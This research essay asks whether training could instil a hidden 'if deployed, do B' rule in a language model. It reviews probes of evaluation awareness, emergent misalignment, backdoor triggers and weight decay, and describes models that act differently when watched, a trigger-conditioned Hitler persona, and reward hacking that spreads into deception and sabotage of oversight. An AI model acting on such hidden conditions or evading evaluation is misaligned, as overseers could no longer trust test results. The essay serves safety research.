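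A model's answer to a direct question also doesn't show whether it had computed the fact while doing the task. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute questioned two versions of Claude after their interactions. Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5 per cent of the evaluations and Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5 per cent. But Opus 4.6 mentioned the possibility unprompted in only 2.3 per cent of cases, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. If Opus 4.6 silently computes the fact each time, a clause could use the result with almost no extra bits. If it works the fact out only when asked, the clause has to include the request.

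### What a probe for testing responds to

Linear probes read a model's activations while it processes an ordinary prompt, which avoids the problem of asking the model directly. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from pairs of short conversations. In one pair, the user asks whether the model is aware of undergoing an evaluation, and the model answers "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. The probe's direction is the difference between the average activations for the two versions. On prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset labelled "testing" or "deployment", the probe they chose for further work reached an AUROC of 0.816. A random direction scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598. They concluded that the probe had found a meaningful feature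 and not a spurious correlation.

Those controls were too weak. The testing prompts in that set are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the deployment prompts are requests from real users. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.993 just by counting words. For example, "choices" indicated testing and "write" indicated deployment. Noël doesn't claim that the word counter beats the probe, because only the word counter learned from the labels. But any direction that responds to the format of a prompt will do well on this set.

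The wording used to build a probe also affects its score. Noël combined six ways of announcing an evaluation with six ways of describing ordinary use, which gave 36 probes for each of four Qwen2.5 models. Changing only the prompts made scores rise with model size in some cases and fall in others. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) had reported that scores rise with size, and *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) had reported the opposite. The 2025 trend remained after the one correction Noël could apply to it. For the 2026 paper, directions built from shuffled labels, which carry no information about evaluation, still reached 70 to 116 per cent of the published scores. The scoring method raises their scores because it takes the best layer and ignores the sign.

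For a clause that conditions on deployment, the probes' directions matter more than their scores. When Noël built two probes from the same wording but different tasks, their directions had a cosine of 0.9995, but with different wordings the cosine was only 0.37. Using a 20-bit pointer requires deployment to be one feature with one address. If each way of describing a test produces its own direction, we don't know which direction the pointer should refer to, or whether the network uses any of them.

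Devbunova separated the format of a prompt from its purpose in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A standard probe, trained to tell benchmark questions from ordinary chat, classified 94.5 per cent of user requests as evaluations after another model had rewritten them in benchmark format. It classified none of the evaluation prompts that looked like casual dialogue as evaluations. A probe trained on all four combinations of format and purpose misclassified only 7.2 per cent of the rewritten requests and classified all the casual evaluations correctly. This is some of the better evidence that the model represents more than format. However, the casual evaluations all came from one collection of dialogues, the deployment prompts all came from another, and the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, so a probe could have done just as well by learning to tell the collections apart.

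A result from Nayan and colleagues raises a similar doubt. They rewrote the Situational Awareness prompts in ways that lowered Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's accuracy from 57.5 to 33.8 per cent, but a probe trained on the original prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. They infer that rewriting disrupts the model's answer but leaves its internal representation intact. However, the probe may be detecting an easier distinction that also survives the rewriting, such as the one between a question about the model's own situation and a request for help. In a separate set of probes, the best score, 0.86, came from a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters, a size at which models could barely tell evaluations from deployment when asked. That score is easier to explain if the probe detects a simple property of the text than if it detects a sophisticated concept of deployment.

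Other data suggest that some such signal exists before fine-tuning. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes from 16 pairs of statements such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and tested whether they could separate real conversations from MASK, a test of honesty. AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer in all six models, which ranged from 7 to 49 billion parameters. In the two Olmo 3 models, where they could compare successive training stages, the signal was present after pretraining and became stronger with fine-tuning. This supports the idea that a clause formed during fine-tuning could use a feature that already exists. However, the feature's direction shifted during the first fine-tuning stage, with a cosine between the old and new directions of 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the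 larger one, and hardly changed after that. By the earlier estimates, a neuron aimed at the old direction could still read the new one if the network wrote the feature strongly enough.

### Getting from a signal to a behaviour

A gate also needs the signal to be present at the layer and word position where it acts. In Nemotron, the 49-billion-parameter model that Heidari and colleagues tested, the probe scored about 0.8 at the last word of the prompt in the earliest layers, but roughly chance in later layers. Averaging over all the words recovered a signal in the middle layers. The model produces its next word from the last position, so a gate acting there late in the network might first have to copy the signal from earlier words, which would take additional weights. Most models may not have this problem. Nayan and colleagues found that the best layer for a probe was typically just before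 the midpoint of the network, which leaves many later layers where a clause could act.

A signal that a probe can read may still have no effect on what a model does. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers disturbed a model's internal computation and then asked the model about it. In two models, a linear probe detected the disturbance 95.8 and 75.0 per cent of the time (chance was 50 per cent), while the models' own reports stayed at chance. A model fine-tuned on this task reported the disturbance almost perfectly. Training can evidently connect such a signal to behaviour by rewarding the connection.

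The signals for evaluation have some connection to behaviour. When Nayan and colleagues added a probe direction to a single layer, the models' AUROC at classifying transcripts changed by at most 0.017. Adding it to three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had larger effects, including a 7.5-percentage-point change in how often harmful requests succeeded. Adding random directions had no such effects.

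Donnelly and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated, and then trained it further to do this without discussing the evaluation. The rule's condition is "this is an evaluation" and B is the section sign. The experiment shows which condition such a clause ends up testing, but not whether a silent clause would form, because training rewarded this one. The model added the sign to 99.7 per cent of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but to 5.0 per cent on HarmBench, which consists of harmful requests. It added the sign to 14.8 per cent of its answers to real user conversations, some of which may resemble tests.

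When the system prompt stated that the model was being evaluated, the figure for HarmBench rose to 94.3 per cent. When the prompt stated that it was not, the sign almost disappeared from every dataset where this was tried. The clause therefore works well when the prompt states whether the model is being evaluated, but it misses most safety tests when the model has to infer this. Without such a statement, it mostly follows cues typical of test questions, such as fixed answer formats.

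Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations, using methods built on the original model. The best linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four datasets, and the best readout of any kind reached 0.717. One probe did slightly worse than chance on real user conversations, yet adding its direction to several layers raised the share of answers with the sign from 14.8 to 37.5 per cent, and subtracting it lowered the share to 0.9 per cent. A direction can evidently influence a clause without being the condition that normally triggers it.

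### Training, testing and observation

Nearly all of these studies compare evaluations with requests from real users, rather than training with deployment. An assistant's training data can include many requests from real users, and these would trigger a clause that tests for a real user, just as staged customer conversations would. A developer may also test an assistant after its release, so that it is deployed and under evaluation at once. The sign remained on 98.3 per cent of the MMLU answers from Donnelly and colleagues' model when the model was told that it was deployed, but on 0.1 per cent when it was told that it was not being evaluated.

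There is less evidence on whether models represent training as a separate condition. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) concerns dropout, which masks random connections during training and which developers normally switch off in deployment. Where developers use it, dropout could indicate training regardless of the prompt. The paper also quotes Anthropic's statement that its recent models "can distinguish the training and deployment distributions". That is closer to what a clause requires than a score on benchmark prompts, but a network could make the distinction without representing it in one direction that a gate can read.

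A deployed assistant may be constantly monitored, so observation needs to be tested separately from deployment. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, did this in 100 debates among copies of GPT-5.2. Some groups were told that researchers were monitoring them, and others that nobody was. The variety of their vocabulary grew by 24 to 25 per cent over a debate when the notice described human monitoring, by 22.2 per cent when it described an automated auditor, and by 17.7 per cent when it described a human audience that wasn't monitoring them. The notices that denied monitoring used much the same words, so the presence of a word like "monitored" doesn't explain the difference. The overall effect was only moderately significant (p = 0.031). The experiment also measured only writing style, and the prompt told the models whether they were being monitored, so the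 result gives no evidence that the model infers observation for itself or represents it as a stable feature.

Most prompts don't mention observation. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) argues that a model given such a prompt differs from one that has been told it is unwatched, because it may have no representation of an observer, present or absent. A clause could gate on "unobserved" by reversing the sign of a gate for "observed", which would take almost no extra bits. But if the observation feature is low on every prompt that doesn't mention an observer, the reversed gate will fire on most of the training data. To avoid this, the clause needs a feature that activates only when there are positive grounds for thinking that nobody is watching. None of the probe studies above looked for such a feature. In many cases there could be no such grounds, because nothing in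 a conversation shows whether a person will later read its log.

### What detection errors add to the description

In the earlier calculation of how closely a neuron has to match a feature's direction, the errors came from an imprecise match. A closer match won't correct errors caused by a feature that doesn't accurately indicate deployment.

Suppose the deployment feature is wrongly active on one training example in 1,000. With a million examples, the clause produces B on 1,000 of them by mistake. Correcting one misfire takes about 20 bits, and listing all 1,000 takes about 11,400, because there are about 2^11,400 ways to choose them. The clause itself took 48 bits in the earlier illustration. Under the 2^-L prior, correcting the errors therefore lowers the probability far more than encoding the pointer, the gate and B together.

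As before, a higher threshold prevents most misfires but makes the clause miss more deployment inputs. To see how many, suppose the feature's values follow two normal distributions with the same spread, one for training and one for deployment. An AUROC of A then means that the two averages are

d = √2 × Φ^-1(A)

standard deviations apart, where Φ^-1 converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. For only one misfire in a million, the threshold has to be 4.75 standard deviations above the training average. The share of deployment inputs that still trigger the clause is 1 − Φ(4.75 − d).

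| AUROC of the feature | Deployment inputs that trigger the clause |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 0.816 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 0.86 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 14 |
| 0.9999 | 7 in 10 |

With a feature as accurate as the probe that Nguyen and colleagues chose, a clause that almost never triggers in training also almost never triggers in deployment. A rate of one in 4,000 could still matter for an assistant that answers millions of requests a day. The table is only a rough guide, because real activations may not be normally distributed that far from the mean. The published scores also come from probes that researchers designed, and a network may have a more accurate signal that they haven't found. That seems more likely for the strongest current models than for the open-weight models in these studies.

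The clause could also combine several features, like the earlier clause "if F1 and F2". Suppose three cues are each wrong on one training example in 1,000, independently of one another. Over a million training examples, a clause that uses one cue would trigger wrongly about 1,000 times, while a clause that requires all three would almost certainly never trigger. Requiring all three adds 50 bits at the earlier rates for pointers and "and", which brings the clause to 98 bits. If each cue detects 90 per cent of deployment inputs, all three together detect about 73 per cent.

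The calculation assumes that the cues' errors are independent, which is doubtful given what we know about the cues. If all three respond to the format of test questions, all three will miss a safety test written as an ordinary request. Suppose a clause produced B whenever the model that Donnelly and colleagues trained detected no sign of an evaluation. On prompts like those in MMLU, the clause would misfire about 3,000 times in a million, and listing the corrections would take about 29,500 bits. On prompts like those in HarmBench, it would misfire 95 per cent of the time, so training on such prompts would expose it almost immediately.

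Conditions stated in the prompt don't have this problem. If no training prompt contains the words "you are now deployed", a clause that tests for that statement can be accurate and still never trigger in training, and a language model already computes what the statement means. As with "if the question is medical", a condition whose added description length researchers have disputed in fine-tuning experiments, the evidence is in the text itself. But the clause has no effect in a deployment where nobody includes the statement.

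## What fine-tuning experiments show about the price of a condition

Researchers have fine-tuned models on data that fit both a rule with the clause "if the question is medical" and a rule without it. The results show which rule the models learn when they almost certainly already represent whether a question is medical.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the discovery that led to the experiments. In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned a model to write insecure code when users asked for programming help. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This effect is called emergent misalignment, because fine-tuning on one narrow kind of harmful behaviour makes a model misaligned, or badly behaved, in general.

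### Bad advice about medicine or about everything

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. Afterwards, about 60 per cent of its answers to medical questions gave bad advice, and about 40 per cent of its answers to general questions were misaligned. According to Soligo, a training example might recommend the wrong vitamin, while the model's answers to general questions included advice to start a pyramid scheme or murder a husband.

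Every training example was about medicine, so the data fit both "give bad advice" and "give good advice, but if the question is medical, give bad advice". The medical feature is true on every training example, unlike a deployment feature, which is false on all of them. The model gave good advice before fine-tuning, so the conditional rule would have left most of its behaviour unchanged. If the condition added almost no description length, one might have expected the model to learn that rule, but it ended up closer to the unconditional one.

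The researchers then tried to train a model to give bad advice only on medicine. They mixed the bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects, which contradicts the unconditional rule. The model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. When they diluted the bad advice 1:12, general misalignment fell to zero, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time, so it had hardly learned the conditional rule either.

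They succeeded by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. The penalty used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions p and q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log2(p(x)/q(x)).

The KL divergence between p and q is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outputs drawn from p with a code designed for q, and it is zero when the two are identical. With a heavy enough penalty on this divergence, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. Lighter penalties sometimes seemed to work too, but those models became generally misaligned when the researchers scaled up the changes from fine-tuning, because they had learned the general behaviour too weakly for it to show before.

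Turner, Soligo and colleagues compared narrow solutions, which affect only medical answers, with general ones. They did this for three kinds of small addition to layer 24 of a 48-layer model:

- A steering vector v is a fixed list of numbers added to the layer's activations on every input, so h becomes h + v.
- A rank-1 adapter adds b(a·h). It reads the activations along one direction, a, and writes along another, b, in proportion to the reading.
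- A rank-32 adapter adds 32 terms of that form.

If the adapter's input and output each had 4,096 numbers, as in the earlier illustrations, these additions would have 4,096, 8,192 and 262,144 adjustable numbers. A rank-1 adapter is much like a gate without a threshold. If a pointed along the model's medical feature and b pointed towards bad advice, the adapter would nearly implement the clause.

The general solution did better in all three cases. It had a lower loss on the medical training data, meaning that it predicted the bad advice more accurately. The narrow solution typically needed a larger norm to reach its own lowest loss, which was still higher than the general solution's. The researchers also tested how well each solution x tolerated noise by replacing it with

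x′ = √(1 − ε²)x + εy,

where y is perpendicular to x. If y is as long as x, the length stays the same and only the direction changes. For example, ε = 0.6 leaves a cosine of 0.8 with the original. At every noise level, the narrow solution's loss rose more than the general solution's. Finally, the researchers removed the penalty from narrow models and continued training, and both the steering vectors and the adapters reverted to the general solution.

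The narrow and general versions of each addition have the same number of parameters, so the condition adds nothing to the parameter count. The versions differ in their norm and in how much noise they tolerate. A solution that tolerates more noise usually has more nearby weight settings that work about as well, so this result supports Pope's claim that extra computation reduces the volume of weight settings, even when the network already has the feature it needs. However, the noise test doesn't measure this loss of volume in bits.

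### Whether the gate misfires

The general solution also fits the training data better, so the comparison isn't purely about simplicity. Its L(D|H) is smaller, so its total description length could be shorter even if its L(H) were no smaller. This surprised one reader of the update, who could see how "be cartoonishly evil" might be simpler than "be normal, except give bad medical advice", but not why it should be better at giving bad medical advice.

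Turner suggested that the narrow model's gate sometimes fails to open on a medical question. The loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the training answer, so a few very low probabilities can raise the average loss more than many moderately low ones. In an invented example, a narrow model gives the training answer a probability of 0.9 on 95 questions out of 100 and 0.001 on the other five. Its average probability is about 0.86 and its average loss is 0.64 bits. A general model that always gives the answer a probability of 0.7 has a lower average probability but also a lower loss, 0.51 bits. Turner didn't claim to have shown that this mechanism was the cause.

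The reader doubted that the gate would misfire, since models are very good at recognising medical questions. The gate could also open whenever it was unsure, and this would not make the model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, such as wanting to invite Hitler to dinner. Another commenter replied that the condition could make the model less confident even if the gate never misfired. Jaw pain, for example, might be a medical or a dental matter. A model with the conditional rule has to allow for the chance that good advice is expected, while a model with the unconditional rule can be fully confident in bad advice.

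Small shortfalls in probability add up over a training set. If the conditional rule gives each training answer a probability of 0.95 where the unconditional rule gives 1, it needs 0.074 more bits per example, or about 444 bits over 6,000 examples. That is about nine times the 48 bits of the illustrative clause. The conditional rule would have to give each answer a probability of about 0.995 to bring the extra bits below 48. Also, no medical example raises the loss when the gate opens too readily, so training can keep lowering the loss by loosening the gate until it is open for every question and the clause has no effect.

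The commenter called this a hypothesis and proposed testing whether the model's confidence in bad advice depends on how medical a question seems. The reader suggested more generally that training reaches a good version of a simple rule sooner, because a complicated rule has a poor gate for a long time first. Under either explanation, a clause can be a disadvantage in training even if it takes very few bits to specify.

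Another commenter reported that, in their experience, changing a model's personality, for instance to make it more helpful, takes less data and training time than teaching it an arbitrary condition, such as giving good answers only when the prompt contains a password. A personality change shifts the outputs in the same way on every input, whereas a condition requires training to find a correlation between input and output. The medical data contain no such correlation, because every question is medical, so a constant shift towards bad advice is enough to fit them.

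The commenter admitted that the distinction isn't sharp, because some personalities include conditions. A model with the personality of someone who games their training might cheat on hard problems and behave well on easy ones. Similarly, a model that has learned from its training text about people who behave well only while someone is watching could acquire the condition "if unobserved" along with the character.

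### What else could favour the general solution

GPT-4o wrote the training data from a prompt that asked for "subtle" misalignment and stressed that it should be narrow and plausible. The commenter who discussed personality found it unsurprising that a model would internalise a two-sentence prompt more easily than a slightly longer one containing a condition. This is also an argument from description length, but it suggests that the result may depend on who wrote the advice. If well-meaning people with mistaken medical beliefs had written the data, the model might have learned those beliefs and remained well behaved on other subjects without needing a condition.

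The penalty could also explain the narrow model's higher loss on medical data, since, as one commenter pointed out, adding a second objective to training usually makes a model worse at the first. This doesn't explain why the narrow solution reverted once the penalty was removed, since training could then have improved it without changing the model's behaviour on other subjects. But the penalty may have led training to a poor narrow solution when a better one existed. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such alternatives in one narrow fine-tuning task by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong runs with better general alignment and a similar or lower training loss. This makes an overlooked narrow solution less likely, though there could still be one that ordinary schedules don't reach.

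Narrow solutions sometimes appear without a penalty. Soligo reports that adapters in layers 29, 30 or 31 can produce them, but the resulting models gave little bad medical advice. Turner, Soligo and colleagues also obtained narrow models by training repeatedly on about four examples with a rank-1 adapter, or on 15 to 25 examples with a rank-32 adapter. These models also gave bad medical advice much less often, and in some cases all the misaligned answers were in Mandarin.

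The most serious confound may be that "misaligned" is an unusually strong concept in language models. A commenter suggested that the characters and texts in the training data mostly do all of these bad things or none of them. The update has some evidence that the concept is unusually strong. The general solution changed the model's answers about twice as much as the narrow one, measured by the divergence, even on medical questions. The researchers suggest that the general direction may be abnormally effective at changing what later layers compute. If so, the conditional rule lost to an unusually strong alternative, and the clause might be a smaller disadvantage with a neutral B, such as answering in rhyme.

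Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that structure already in the model affects how far bad behaviour spreads. A model's activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also moved the activations in similar directions on training and test questions, as expected if the change does not depend on the subject.

It is also unclear whether the winning rule was unconditional. In a comment on the group's earlier work, Peter Johnson argues that bad medical advice is much closer to bad relationship advice than insecure code is, and that the jump from code is quite hard to achieve. If most of the general questions invited advice, the model could have learned "if someone wants advice, give bad advice", which is still conditional. Soligo replies that going from a wrong vitamin to murder is a large change of subject.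 She also cites work by OpenAI in which training a model on reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating, increased deception and sabotage of oversight. Even so, the model in the update gave bad answers more often on medical questions than on general ones. The result is therefore stronger evidence that training favors a broad condition over a narrow one than that it favors no condition at all.

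### When the training data include the contrast

A clause can improve the fit if the training data show how the model should behave both when the condition is true and when it is false. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models general questions with and without a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) telling them to format their answers as Python code. The models often gave misaligned answers when given this prompt, but almost always gave aligned answers without it, even when 90 per cent of the training data was insecure code.

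In a second experiment, the training recipes were poisonous if they contained fish and harmless otherwise. Harmful recipes made up 10 to 30 per cent of the data. None of the models gave misaligned answers to general questions. But when the harmful share was 20 per cent, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 4.3 per cent of the time to a question about making quick money in the maritime industry, and 8.7 per cent of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip. This is weaker evidence that the models learned the condition, because the rates are low and the general questions are so unlike recipes that the poisonous recipes might have had little effect on the answers even without it.

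Far fewer examples can be enough if something in the prompt marks them clearly. One dataset combined 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions included the same unusual formatting instruction. After training, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when the instruction was present and behaved normally when it was absent.

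The table compares these results with those for medical advice. The percentages are rates of bad or misaligned answers, except in the last row, which gives how often the model said its name was Hitler.

| Training data | Condition absent | Condition present |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | About 40% | About 60% |
| Bad medical advice, with a penalty on changes elsewhere | 0% | Up to 65% |
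| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 | 0% | Under 5% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% conversation (GPT-4o) | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% conversation (GPT-4o) | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90 marked examples and 3,000 ordinary ones | Nothing unusual | 31% |

Mixing in ordinary conversation confined the misalignment to code-like prompts, but mixing in good advice on other subjects failed to confine it to medicine. This is probably because code and conversation differ greatly in format, while bad medical advice and good financial advice differ mainly in subject. A gate based on format may be easier to learn than one based on subject, even if the network represents both. But the experiments also used different models and training methods, so format may not be the whole explanation.

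Models can also learn more complicated conditions. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that behave unusually only under conditions defined by meaning. About 5 per cent of the training examples showed the behaviour with its condition present, and another 5 per cent were near-misses, which paired prompts on related subjects with ordinary answers. One model learned a condition of the form "if F1 and F2" from this small share of the data, showing a political slant only when the user both claimed a federal government position and asked about policy.

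The number of examples gives a very rough upper limit on a clause's description length. A learner that minimises L(H) + L(D|H) adds a clause only if it saves more bits on the data than it adds to the rule. Suppose the model without the clause would give each of the 90 Hitler answers a probability of about one in a thousand. The clause could then save at most about 10 bits per example, or 900 bits for all 90. The pointer, the gate and B together would therefore have to take fewer than 900 bits, compared with about 82,000 for writing out the raw weights of a new gate. Real fine-tuning doesn't minimise this sum, and here it went through the data seven times, so the estimate could be far off. Still, it suggests that the short codes match fine-tuning's behaviour better than a full list of weights does, at least when the clause improves predictions on the examples.

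### Conditions without a new gate

A clause may not need a new gate. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, examined what adapters add to the language model Gemma 3 12B. For several tasks, they compared the additions at 20 positions in a training prompt with those at 20 positions in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the additions lay along the same line, so the adapter had learned something close to a steering vector, with little dependence on the input.

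They then trained a single steering vector on a task that does require a condition. The model had to choose a risky option when the prompt contained a trigger and a safe option otherwise. They added the same vector at the last position of every prompt, with or without the trigger. On new prompts of the same kind, the model followed the condition almost perfectly.

A possible explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which one position in a text takes in information from earlier positions. The current position produces a list of numbers called a query, and each earlier position produces a key, k. The higher the product of the two, the more information the current position takes from the earlier one. If W is the matrix that turns activations into queries, adding a vector x to the activations h changes the product, in simplified form, from k·Wh to

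k·Wh + k·Wx.

The added term can be large for the trigger's key and small for every other key. When the trigger is present, the last position then takes in information from it, which pushes the model towards the risky option. To test this explanation, the researchers restored the original queries in all the relevant layers, and the trigger stopped working. They describe the evidence as preliminary.

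In this case the network's existing attention machinery acts as the gate, and fine-tuning only has to supply x. The narrow steering vector for medical advice must work similarly, since it too is added on every input but affects only medical answers. Both results support the view that a network with general machinery for conditions needs little extra description for a new one. A raw steering vector still has thousands of entries, but they may not need to be exact, since Wang and colleagues found that repeated training runs on a different task produced vectors pointing in quite different directions. In the trigger experiment, neither the steering vector nor the adapters enabled the model to report reliably that it had a trigger, so what it learned did not generalise far.

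In other experiments, a condition was true on every training example, as in the medical experiment, but the model learned the conditional rule. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler data again, with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" on every example. In seven out of ten runs, the model then gave its name as Hitler at most 1 per cent of the time without the system prompt. With the prompt, it did so almost every time. The effect was weaker when GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. The model was then almost never misaligned on general questions, but the rate rose to 7.1 per cent when the questions had a similar educational framing.

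The likely reason is that GPT-4.1 already follows system prompts, so much of the conditional rule was in the network before fine-tuning. An instruction to adopt an unexpected character makes the Hitler answers less surprising, so training doesn't have to change how the model behaves without the instruction. The original chat model, by contrast, had no tendency to give bad advice on medical questions, so training had to create that connection. Whether a network already connects F to something like B therefore seems to matter more than whether it represents F.

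The conditions that models learned in this way were often vague. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also triggered the Hitler persona, although it means the opposite. So did "When roleplaying, be funny!", at rates from 0 to 90 per cent across training runs. When a different system prompt was used in training, only close variants of that prompt triggered the persona. All of these conditions fit the data equally well, because no training example showed the model behaving normally under a similar prompt. The near-misses in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* are examples of that kind, and they made up as large a share of the data as the examples of the behaviour.

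## What training does to a clause it never tests

In the fine-tuning experiments, the condition was either true on every example or part of a contrast in the data, so the examples could strengthen or weaken its connection to behaviour. If a deployment feature is inactive throughout training, the examples can do neither. Even if the clause "if deployed, do B" takes only 48 bits, some process has to write it into the weights, and it has to stay there until deployment.

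Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts weights in proportion to the activations they carry, so it doesn't change a weight that carries only the deployment feature, which is inactive during training. It also doesn't change the weights into and out of a gate neuron that never fires. A clause could still appear by accident, from the random starting weights or as a side effect of other changes, but no training example pushes the network towards it. Training examples can, however, push the network to depend on the opposite feature, "this is training", which is active on all of them.

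### Depending on a feature that never changes

A made-up linear example shows how. Suppose an output has to equal c on every training example, where c is the strength of the assistant's tendency to do A. The output has two inputs. One is a bias, which is always 1. The other is an "in training" feature, which has size a on every training example and drops to 0 in deployment. If the weights on them are w1 and w2, the data require

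w1 + a·w2 = c.

The unconditional solution puts everything on the bias, with w1 = c and w2 = 0. But the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights is

w1 = c/(1 + a²), w2 = ca/(1 + a²).

If a feature always equals a in training, the minimum-norm solution for a constant output c uses both the bias and the feature's weight. Its squared norm is c²/(1 + a²), compared with c² for the bias alone. With a = 1, both weights are c/2, so the squared norm is c²/2 and the output drops to c/2 if the feature switches off in deployment. With a = 2, the squared norm is c²/5 and the output drops to c/5. A solution that depends on a constant feature can therefore have a lower norm than one that doesn't, although the unconditional solution has a shorter description if the description lists the non-zero weights.

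Gradient descent finds this solution even without a penalty on the norm if both weights start at zero, because every step changes them in the ratio 1 to a. From other starting points, it needs weight decay. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) trains a model with the same arithmetic on a single example, in which both inputs are 1 and the output should be 2. The weights start at −1 and 1 and reach about 0 and 2 within 10 steps, which fits the example. Weight decay then moves them to about 1 and 1 over the next few hundred steps.

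Musat's model is meant to learn addition, so the drift to equal weights is an improvement. If the second input were the "in training" feature, the same weights would make the output fall from 2 to 1 in deployment. The drift from weights of 0 and 2 would still have reduced the dependence on that feature, because those weights would make the output fall to 0. If the model had started with all its weight on the bias, the same weight decay would have created the dependence.

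In the example, A only fades when the feature switches off, which is much less than a conditional rule with its own B. If c is the change that fine-tuning made to an earlier model, the deployed assistant would slip part of the way back to its earlier behaviour. It would not start to hide flaws in code unless the earlier model had that tendency. The outcome could be stranger if the feature turned negative in deployment instead of switching off. At −a, the output would be c(1 − a²)/(1 + a²), which for a = 2 is −0.6c, a weakened reversal of A. Even that reversal would follow arithmetically from A and the feature, without any part of the network specifying a separate behaviour.

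The size of the effect depends on what training minimises. The table shows the example with a = 2 under four assumptions. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, rescales the steps so that both weights change by the same amount. Many training recipes exempt biases from weight decay, which eventually moves the whole output onto the bias.

| What determines the weights | Weight on the bias | Weight on the training feature | Output left in deployment |
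|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of squared weights | 0.2c | 0.4c | 20% |
| Smallest sum of absolute weights | 0 | 0.5c | None |
| Adam, starting from zero | 0.33c | 0.33c | 33% |
| Weight decay that exempts the bias | c | 0 | 100% |

Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026) prove in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* that such differences can be extreme. They consider linear regression with far more features than examples, no noise, and a true rule that uses only a few of the features. They construct a family of norms that vary with a single setting. The solution with the smallest norm always fits the training data perfectly. On one side of a threshold in that setting, it also recovers the true rule exactly, but on the other side it does as badly on new data as a model that always answers zero.

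The linear example also exaggerates the effect because it has only two inputs. If 100 inputs of size 1 were active on every training example, minimizing the sum of squared weights would give each input a weight of c/100, and switching one off would remove 1 per cent of the output. A real assistant probably has many activations that hardly vary in training, and how much of A fades depends on how many of them change in deployment.

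### Weight decay on an unused branch

Now suppose that a clause has somehow got into the weights. No training example triggers it, so none corrects it, but weight decay shrinks its weights anyway. In AdamW, the version of Adam that applies weight decay as a separate step, a weight w that gets no adjustment from the examples changes at each step to

(1 − ηλ)w,

where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. At a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1, the weight loses one part in 100,000 per step and halves in about 69,000 steps. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32f*, starts from a learning rate of 0.0004 with the same decay, which would halve an unused weight in about 17,000 steps. By contrast, a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 would shrink it by only a tenth of one per cent. A clause that forms early in a long training run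 is therefore much more exposed to weight decay than one that forms in a short final stage.

The branch can fail long before its weights reach zero. Suppose a gate has a threshold of 5 and typically gets a reading of 10 in deployment. If decay halves the incoming weights but not the threshold, the typical reading falls to 5 and the gate barely opens. If decay also halves the threshold, the gate still opens, but its signal is half as strong. The outgoing weights have halved too, so the push towards B falls to a quarter of its original strength.

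This kind of shrinking doesn't depend on AdamW. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) describes a whole class of training methods with the inequality

‖W(t+1)‖² ≤ (1 − λ)‖W(t)‖² + ρ(t),

where W is a matrix of weights, λ is now the fraction of the squared norm that each step removes, and ρ(t) is the growth that the training task causes. The paper has a proof that the inequality covers ordinary gradient descent, AdamW and two newer methods, Muon and Lion, provided the gradients stay within bounds. For a matrix that serves only a silent branch, the task causes no growth and only the shrinking is left.

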